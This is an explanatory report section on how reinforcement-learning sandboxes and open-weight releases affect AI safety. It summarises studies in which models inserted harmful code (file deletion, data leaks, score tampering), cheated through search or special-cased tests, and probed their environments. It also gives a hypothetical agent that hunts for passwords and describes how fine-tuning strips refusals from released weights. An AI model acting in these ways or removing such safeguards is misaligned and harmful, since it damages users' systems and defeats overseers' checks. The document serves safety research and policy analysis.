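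### Harmful code that the tests didn't require

In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied harmful actions that don't help a model pass its tests. They trained eight models, with 4 to 14 billion weights, on ordinary programming problems. A program ran each answer and scored it against test cases. The only unusual part was a system prompt that gave the model a reason to do harm. One prompt described a developer whose career depended on a score recorded in a file. A model could solve the problem and also add a few lines that changed the recorded score.

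The researchers wrote 36 prompts that asked outright for a harmful action, 36 that hinted at one and 36 that gave only background information. Each training run lasted at most 20 steps and counted as risky if even one output did something harmful, such as deleting a file, using up memory or sending data to another server.

When given only background information, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did something harmful in 74.4% of runs. The other four models that answered without reasoning first did something harmful in 21% to 29% of runs. The rates for the three reasoning models were 3.3%, 5.8% and 27.5%, apparently because they focused on the programming problem and tended to ignore the system prompt.

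Harmful answers can be rare and still appear in most runs. If a run produced 32 answers in each of 20 steps and each answer had a 0.2% chance of being harmful, about 72% of runs would contain at least one. These figures therefore don't mean that Llama wrote harmful code 74.4% of the time. Rare harmful outputs still matter when a machine executes them, because a single one can delete a file.

In another test, the researchers put the background information in a file beside the programming problem instead of in the system prompt. The scores of the two reasoning models they tested this way rose from 3.3% to 84.2% and from 5.8% to 69.2%. But the researchers named the file "important_msg.txt" and instructed the models to miss nothing important and to consider everything they found. The higher scores may therefore reflect obedience to planted text more than the models' own motives.

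The researchers also followed one case for 60 steps, in which the system prompt explicitly told the model to leak data. When only the programming tests determined the reward, the share of harmful answers fell quickly to a low level, though not to zero, because the model had mostly written harmful code instead of a solution and so failed the tests. When the researchers added a reward for following instructions, the share rose. This would be expected, since their grader gave 10 points to an answer that attempted both the leak and the programming problem, but only 4 to a clean solution. A sandbox that blocked the leak would not have changed the score, because the grader only checked whether the code was there.

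Zhang and colleagues observe that several open-source projects for RL on code use no sandbox. One widely available sandbox, SandboxFusion, allows access to the network and local files by default. Even a stricter sandbox may not stop a program from filling the disk or slowing down the training run. The researchers caution that the risks they found usually require special background information or a carefully built environment, and probably occur only occasionally in current practice.

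### Whether isolation improves behaviour

Better isolation can improve what a model learns by preventing some bad strategies from succeeding. If an agent can't download a known fix, trying to do so earns no reward and wastes effort. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the evaluation company Scale AI found models using search tools to look up benchmark answers. Blocking those sources prevents this, whether or not the model is trying to cheat.

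In special-casing, the cheating is in the submitted answer, so it doesn't depend on a weakness in the sandbox. A microVM prevents it no better than a container does. To prevent it, the developer has to change the tests or the reward.

Isolation can also make cheating more likely. OpenAI found that its agents probed their surroundings most when expected tools or internet access were missing. In the spreadsheet task, the sandbox correctly blocked the documents, but this made the task impossible. The developer should have supplied copies or removed the task.

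A barrier that usually holds but occasionally fails may do the most to reinforce attempts to get past it. If one attempt in a thousand gets through and earns the only reward in its group, it receives the largest possible advantage, and the model becomes more likely to try the same route again. A developer can prevent this by withholding the reward from any rollout that crosses a boundary, but only if the monitors detect the crossing.

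Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the claim that isolation makes models better behaved. To test it, researchers would have to train copies of the same model under weak and strong isolation, then compare how they behave in new settings. The tasks and graders would have to stay the same, because a change in either could also alter the model's behaviour.

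## What control developers lose when they release weights

Every limit described so far depends on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own computers, which the developer does not control.

### What people download

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and train further. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send text and get text back through a website or an API (a connection that lets other programs use the model). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists levels in between, including hosted models that customers can fine-tune. The customer supplies the training examples, but the developer trains the model on its own computers and keeps the new weights.

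"Open source" is a stricter term. An open-source licence lets anyone use, study, modify and share a model for any purpose, and many researchers also expect the training data and code. OLMo comes with both, according to AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, but most well-known downloadable models don't. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that OpenAI described the training data of its gpt-oss models only as trillions of tokens, mainly on science, programming and general knowledge, so people can run and modify gpt-oss without knowing which texts it was trained on. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) defines openness by the weights alone, because many of the risks arise when the developer gives up sole control of the weights.

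OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 117 billion weights in a file of about 65 gigabytes. Training it took 2.1 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s, but downloading it over a one-gigabit connection takes about nine minutes. It runs on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, and the smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

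OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the released models to stop refusing harmful requests, "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access".

### Who holds each control

| Control | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The developer decides whether customers may fine-tune it | Anyone with the weights and enough computing power |
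| Action space and tools | The developer for its own tools, customers for theirs | Whoever runs the model |
| Isolation | The developer for its own machines, customers for theirs | Whoever runs the machine |
| Monitoring | The developer can check requests and replies | The host or user, if they choose to |
| Filters outside the model | The developer | The host or user, who can leave them out |
| Updates | The developer can replace the model for everyone | Each host or user decides |
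| Withdrawal of access | The developer can close an account or shut the model down | A host can do this for its own customers, but nobody can for every copy |
| Knowledge of who uses it | The developer has accounts, payments and logs | The developer may have little more than download counts |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute (AISI), July 2026) describes the loss of such options as permanent.

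The developer of a hosted model also lacks some controls. If a customer connects the model to a shell on their own computer, the customer decides what that shell can reach. But the model's commands still come from the developer's servers, so the developer can detect a suspicious one and stop answering. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, then used its findings to strengthen its safeguards.

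A host, such as a cloud company, can also run a downloaded model for paying customers. The host can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts much as the original developer could. This arrangement is more likely for very large models because few individuals own the hardware to run them. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion weights. At 4.25 bits each, the precision OpenAI used for most of gpt-oss, they would take up about 395 gigabytes and require at least five 80-gigabyte GPUs.

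But users who dislike one host's rules can look for another, and the hardware barrier doesn't last. *Open-weight models*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer GPUs match the most advanced models within a year.

A developer can make some controls easier for others to use. OpenAI did not penalise gpt-oss for what it wrote in its reasoning, because penalties can teach a model to hide its intentions. This should help hosts that want to monitor the reasoning, though OpenAI warns them not to show it to users unfiltered. Instructions in a system prompt are less dependable. In one test, the prompt forbade a phrase unless a secret condition was met, and users tried to make the model write it anyway. The larger gpt-oss model passed 78% of the time, compared with 92% for OpenAI's closed o4-mini.

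### A fault found a month after launch

Suppose a developer launches a programming agent and discovers a month later that, when its commands keep failing, the agent searches the computer for passwords and tries them. If the developer hosts the model, it can respond in stages:

1. Within hours, it blocks replies that match the pattern or turns off the agent's tools.
2. It searches its logs for conversations in which this happened and warns the customers.
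3. It restores an earlier version that lacks the fault, or withdraws the model.
4. It trains and tests a corrected version, then sends every request to that one.

The fault can stop spreading within a day, but none of this undoes a break-in that has already happened, and the logs may not show everything the agent did on customers' machines.

Anthropic withdrew two hosted models almost that quickly in June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both for everyone late that day. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks, and described the problem as narrow. Fortune (2026) reported that the government allowed a small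 group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again two weeks later, and that worldwide access to Fable 5 returned a few days after that.

The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off all its customers, presumably because it couldn't check each person's nationality. A developer that hosts its model may know its users' accounts but little about the people behind them. Still, OpenAI could not have carried out any version of this order for gpt-oss.

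If the developer in the example had released the agent's weights, it would have no logs to search and no complete list of people to warn. It could publish a warning and a corrected version, ask Hugging Face to remove the old file, and ask cloud hosts to switch to the corrected version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can roll back all existing copies and developers can't guarantee that users will adopt an update.

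Suppose 10,000 organisations run the agent and 95% switch to the corrected version within a month. The other 500 still run the faulty one. Some may have fine-tuned the old weights and would have to repeat that work on the new ones. Others may not have heard the warning. Anyone who wants a model that breaks into accounts can also learn from the warning which version to keep.

### Why the sandbox stays behind

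Network rules, virtual machines and monitors are programs and settings on the developer's computers, so copying a model's weights doesn't copy them.

For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to browse the web and run Python code. The released model can still write requests for those tools in the right format, but whoever runs it has to supply the browser and the Python environment. OpenAI published basic software for this, which users can replace with anything that accepts the same requests.

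The download also doesn't include the protections OpenAI used in its own tests. When gpt-oss browsed the web during some biology tests, OpenAI filtered out results from blocked sites, used a classifier to flag possible cheating and had people review every flagged attempt. A downloaded copy browses without these checks unless its new operator builds similar ones. OpenAI called its report on gpt-oss a model card instead of a system card because other people would build the systems around the model and make their own decisions about safety.

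People who run released weights may isolate the model well, badly or not at all. A hospital could run it in a microVM on a network with no outside connections, which would keep patients' data more private than sending it to a hosted model. A company might use a container but give it a folder of passwords and unrestricted internet access. A hobbyist might let the model run commands directly on a laptop that holds family photographs.

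The model's habits can make the effects of poor isolation worse. In a disposable container, deleting the wrong file has no consequences unless it affects the reward, so RL may not have taught the model to be careful with files that the tests never use, which on the hobbyist's laptop might include the photographs.

A sandbox that users control can protect them from the model's mistakes, but it doesn't protect other people from the users. Someone who wants to attack a website will give the model whatever network access the attack requires. Users can also run more RL with their own tools and rewards, perhaps using one of the open-source projects that have no sandbox.

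### What licences and law still reach

OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, together with a usage policy. Some developers set stricter terms. Epoch AI classifies Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as open weights with restricted use.

A licence can influence a company that has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the model. To enforce it, the developer has to learn about the violation, identify the person responsible and find a court that will act. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025), summarising work by Kapoor and colleagues, notes that restrictions on the use of released weights are hard to enforce.

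The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers, the companies or people who put general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Article 53(2) exempts providers of some open models from two of these duties: keeping technical documentation and giving information to businesses that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

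The accountancy firm BDO's guide *Navigating the AI Act* explains that a model whose licence allows only non-commercial use doesn't qualify for the Act's open-source exemption. A developer that tries to control its model through the licence may therefore lose the exemption. Exempt providers must still comply with copyright law and produce a summary of the training content.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure the model's safety and security, even if the model is open source. The law can require a developer to assess and reduce risks before release, but the developer still can't recall the weights afterward.

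People who modify an open model can become providers. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines cover when a modification makes someone a provider. The guidelines aren't binding, but they indicate how regulators are likely to interpret the Act. A company that substantially retrains an open model and sells the result in Europe may therefore take on duties of its own. Regulators would have much more trouble finding someone who retrains a model at home and shares it anonymously.

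Free and open-source AI systems are generally exempt from the Act, but they lose that exemption if someone puts them into service for a purpose the Act classes as high-risk, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*. In the United States, the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk covered certain closed models but apparently no open ones, The Next Web reported in August 2026 in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

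### What users gain

Users gain many of the controls that a developer loses. When a company retires a hosted model, every application that depends on it has to switch to another or stop working. AI Central describes this happening to users of two Claude models in June 2026. A downloaded model keeps working for as long as someone has a machine to run it. The developer can't withdraw it from anyone, whether they are a criminal, a hospital or a research group.

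Kapoor and colleagues list five benefits of open models: they spread decision-making power, reduce market concentration, increase innovation, accelerate science and make AI more transparent. As an example of the scientific benefit, Tang and colleagues could trace subliminal learning through the weights of Pythia and OLMo because both models were available to download. AISI also uses open weights for some of its safety research. But without the training data, outsiders can't fully audit what a model learned from.

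Open models can also be much cheaper. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that Revolut, a European online bank, cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models.

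Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* presents the argument about power as one about ownership. Users truly own an AI only if they download its weights; otherwise, a company provides it as a service on its own terms. The essay also acknowledges that once weights can be downloaded, no gatekeeper can stop criminals from using the same model.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the important question is how much an open model adds to the risk that already exists, which they call its marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their method in six steps:

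1. Specify the threat, including who might cause harm and how.
2. Estimate the risk without open models.
3. Consider the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that releasing the weights adds to the risk.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Suppose that out of 1,000 groups attempting some kind of attack, 20 would succeed using web search and existing models, and 25 would succeed if they also had a new open model. The new model's marginal risk is the 5 additional successes. This comparison keeps people from blaming the model for harm that would have happened anyway. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier research and often found too little evidence to establish a marginal risk. The models available now are far more capable.

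The method can miss risk that builds up when many developers release models one after another. If each of six releases adds 5 successful attacks, the total rises from 20 to 50, yet every developer can truthfully say it added only 5. The baseline can even change during a single assessment. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss's biological capabilities mainly with those of DeepSeek R1-0528, then added two newer open models that came out while it was testing. It concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) criticises this kind of comparison as a moving target. A developer could reduce the problem by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available before the first of these releases.

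### How far open models lag

The marginal risk also depends on what closed models already offer. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that, on its index of general capability, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

AISI's July 2026 study found that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it ran fewer such tests, and the simulated network had no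 active defenders.

Epoch AI's newer estimate, from 16 October, puts GLM-5.3's cyber lag at 6 to 7 months. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't necessarily mean the gap has grown. The lag also can't be used to predict what open models will do next. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI cautions that its July results don't show whether open models will make similar jumps.

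The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. If it stays between four and seven months, an ability that first appears in a closed model in January will reach open weights between May and August. Until then, the closed model's developer can limit who uses the ability, and defenders with access can look for weaknesses and fix them. They also have to deliver the fixes quickly. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

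### Where the companies disagree

Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) urges US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Meta, Microsoft and Mistral were among the first signatories. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI also signed, although both keep their most capable models closed.

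The signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They also warn that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

Hugging Face's response to the July breach supports part of their case. Safeguards on advanced Claude models blocked the company's attempts to reverse-engineer the attack because they misclassified its work as an attack, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. This is good evidence that a provider's filters can obstruct a legitimate defender, but weaker evidence that defenders gain more than attackers when everyone has the weights. A critic quoted by The Next Web points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer.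 Closed developers could also give selected defenders fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did when it restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group first.

In a July statement from Anthropic responding to the debate, chief executive Dario Amodei denied ever advocating a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that forbidding US businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals. But he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine could take years.

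Both sides have commercial interests in the outcome, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones. Tests could still help settle their factual disagreement, and Amodei proposes mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The timing of tests matters more for open models, because a safeguard meant to reach every copy has to be in the weights before the first download. If a test misses something in a hosted model, the developer can still change the filters, the tools or the model itself.

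## Safeguards that can stay in released weights

Before publishing weights, a developer decides what the model learns, which tests it has to pass, and whether and when anyone else gets a copy. A safeguard can accompany a download only if it is part of the weights, and the people who download the weights can change them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls this tampering. It can happen by accident, because fine-tuning on common, harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

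### Leaving knowledge out of the training text

Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse certain requests, but the knowledge it would need to answer them stays in the weights, and a little fine-tuning can get the model to answer them. Filtering the pretraining data is meant to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology that is relevant to biological weapons. They built the filter in three steps:

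1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the sensitive subjects.
2. A program searched all the training text for these terms. About 92% of the documents passed.
3. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could then read the flagged documents and clear the harmless ones.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. For the first 500 billion tokens, both filtering methods removed every flagged document, which made up 8.4% of the total. For the last 50 billion, the stricter method again removed every flagged document, while the milder one used the classifier and removed only 5%. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

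The researchers tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading.

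The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either.

In absolute terms, this is a modest barrier. The fine-tuning used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power. The research datasets and tests they drew on, which also covered chemistry and cybersecurity, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. They did not test how much the difficulty of obtaining data would slow an attacker.

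Filtered models also answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied passages.

Once the weights are released, the developer can no longer block a dangerous answer. Filtering the pretraining data partly makes up for this, but only when the answer would have come from what the model learned in training. No safeguard in the weights can limit which tools, files or networks a later user connects. O'Brien and colleagues note that people who could find the right documents with a search engine may not gain much from a model that reads them. A model might still help someone who can't interpret the documents they find.

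The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering is more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or agree to a harmful request. Cybersecurity knowledge is difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need many of the same facts.

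How much text a filter removes also matters. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Half of that text still leaves a model plenty to learn from, so this result is weak evidence against removing all of it.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety. The content they filter varies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data, and treats filters designed for individual harms as future work.

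### Training a safeguard to resist removal

Developers can also train a model so that its safeguards are harder to remove. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced an influential method called TAR. Ordinary safety training improves the weights as they are, while TAR tries to improve how the weights will behave after an attack:

1. Start with a model that already has a safeguard, and fine-tune a copy for 64 steps as an attacker might.
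2. Measure how much of the restricted knowledge the copy has recovered.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the next copy will recover less, while keeping the model's ordinary abilities as close as possible to what they were.

For restricted knowledge, the researchers repeated this 750 times. The training minimises

total loss = a × (average safeguard loss after simulated attacks) + b × (loss on ordinary text)

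where a and b set the balance between resistance and usefulness. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the attacked copy would mean working backwards through all 64 steps. TAR instead treats the attack's changes as fixed, which is cheaper but only approximate.

How long the safeguard lasted depended on the choice of safeguard loss. When the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's predictions worse, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. When they instead rewarded the attacked copy for being uncertain, with its probability spread over many tokens, the safeguard eventually held through all the steps.

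They tested TAR on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, using up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 25%.

| Restricted subject | No safeguard | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks, on average | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
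| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

The other methods they tested lost most of their effect in biosecurity, where scores after the attacks rose to between 61% and 66%. But TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points, a serious drawback for a developer whose users can choose another model. Some attacks were also much more successful than the average. When the researchers used TAR to protect refusals instead of restricting knowledge, harmful requests still succeeded 63.9% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

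Later tests have been less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly because two other groups had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues write that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, but that the best result in tests by other groups is only several hundred.

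In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tests comparable. They tampered with 21 open-weight models in nine ways and searched for the most effective settings in each case. Five of the models had extra defences, including a TAR model released by its original developers. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing answer. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

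An attacker needs only one method that works. If a defence had a 90% chance of stopping each of nine unrelated attacks, it would stop all nine only 39% of the time. Real attacks are related, so the true figure would differ, but a good average is still weak evidence about the worst case.

*TamperBench* measured whether models refuse, so its results don't contradict those for data filtering, which leaves the model without the knowledge. But they suggest that developers shouldn't rely on trained refusals to survive a release. Tamper-resistant training partly replaces the developer's control over who may fine-tune the model by making some fine-tuning slower or more expensive. It can't prohibit any fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

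### Attacking the model before anyone else can

If other people can remove a model's safeguards, the developer needs to know what the model can do without them. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it as a hostile user might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumed attacker as having technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

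The researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, which reduced its refusals to almost zero and could leave its general abilities intact. They then used RL to improve it at biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the model practised on specialist questions with a web browser. For cybersecurity, it worked on 264 challenges, mostly from security competitions, in a container with a terminal and a browser. The researchers blocked websites that contained the solutions so that the model would have to solve them itself.

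Under OpenAI's internal policy, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below this level, and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. In cybersecurity, retraining helped little, and gpt-oss stayed below o3. No model got through any of the simulated networks without hints.

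OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not advance them much, which contributed to its decision to publish the model. The comparison was biased toward making gpt-oss look riskier, because the other open models did not get the same hostile training. But Wallace and colleagues may have underestimated what gpt-oss can do, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple.

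The conclusion applied to one model in August 2025. Open models have since become much better at cyber tasks, as the 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 showed. Those tests differ from OpenAI's and don't cover biology, but a developer releasing a model now can't rely on the gpt-oss result. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

A developer can't withdraw released weights after discovering a danger in use. Worst-case testing partly makes up for this by looking for dangers before release, but it can't help with dangers that the testers missed or that new tools create. For example, the gpt-oss weights haven't changed since release, but someone can connect them to better agent software than OpenAI had when it ran the tests.

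Few developers have reported such tests. Casper and colleagues examined documentation for ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, each from a different developer. Six developers mentioned choosing training data for safety, but only OpenAI described testing its model after hostile fine-tuning. None mentioned tamper-resistant training. The other developers may have done more than they reported.

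Z.ai, whose GLM-4.5 report mentioned none of the safeguards in that survey, has since written the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. In it, Tse and colleagues argue that test results should trigger precautions earlier for an open model than for a hosted one, because no filter or account ban will reduce the risk. The framework doesn't cover loss of control, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. I doubt that justifies leaving it out, because a model that probes its surroundings may meet fewer barriers on a private laptop than in a training cluster.

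### Releasing in stages, or not at all

A developer can publish the weights of a hosted model later but can't take back weights it has already published. In a staged release, the developer therefore lets a small group use the model first, then offers it more widely on its own servers, and publishes the weights only if no serious problems turn up.

Hosting a model before releasing its weights can expose rare failures that testing misses. In a hypothetical case where a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, a test with 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of including even one case, but 10 million hosted conversations would include about 100. If someone recognises the problem, the developer can correct the model before anyone downloads it. The developer would still learn little about what people will do with the weights once they can modify them, though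 it would learn more by offering hosted fine-tuning.

Casper and colleagues also discuss ways to give people only part of a model. The developer could keep some layers on a server, but the user's computer would have to contact that server for every token, and attackers can reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Encryption could let people hold a model that runs only on inputs the developer has approved. Current methods are practical for models with tens of millions of weights, but the larger gpt-oss model has more than a thousand times as many.

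The clearest decisions of this kind in 2026 concerned closed models. After the June restrictions on Anthropic, access to Mythos 5 could return in steps because the company had kept control of the weights. OpenAI withheld a model at an even earlier stage by choosing not to resume training the one behind the September breach.

There is less evidence about staged release of open weights. Casper and colleagues found no mention of it in the reports they examined, although some developers may have staged releases without reporting it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ too much in capability and risk to fit in a single category. This supports deciding model by model instead of applying one rule to all open weights.

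A staged release lets the developer keep its controls for longer, and withholding the weights lets it keep them indefinitely, but neither prevents another company from publishing a similar model. Withholding also denies researchers and users the benefits of their own copy, so it makes most sense when tests show a serious danger that the other safeguards can't reduce.

### Recognising copies after release

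Developers can also try to find out where their released models go. A model watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights or in the model's behaviour that identifies a copy. Other methods compare two sets of weights to check whether one was derived from the other. Both techniques could help investigators trace a harmful model to its source, or help a developer enforce a licence.

Casper and colleagues report that common changes, such as fine-tuning or compressing the weights to save memory, can make current watermarks undetectable. Tracing the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and models that combine several parents are harder to trace. These methods recover some of the developer's lost knowledge of how people use its model, but they can't show what a private copy is doing or stop it.

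### What remains unmeasured

The evidence for data filtering comes mainly from small models. O'Brien and colleagues used models with 6.9 billion weights that had not been trained for conversation or tool use. A larger model might piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless documents, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more thorough filtering.

At the time of their paper, Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had directly tested how well a large filtered model performs complex tasks with a search tool. Finding the right document is much harder than reading an answer in the prompt, and a model that knows little biology may search badly, as a person with the same gap would. Researchers could test this by giving a filtered model and an unfiltered one the same tools and comparing them on tasks that take many steps.

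Researchers also need better ways to measure the resources an attack requires. Most studies count fine-tuning steps, but a thousand extra steps may cost very little, while a good dataset could take experts months to build. *TamperBench* provides a common set of attacks, but it doesn't establish how long any safeguard would delay a well-funded group, or whether the delay would give defenders enough time to prepare.
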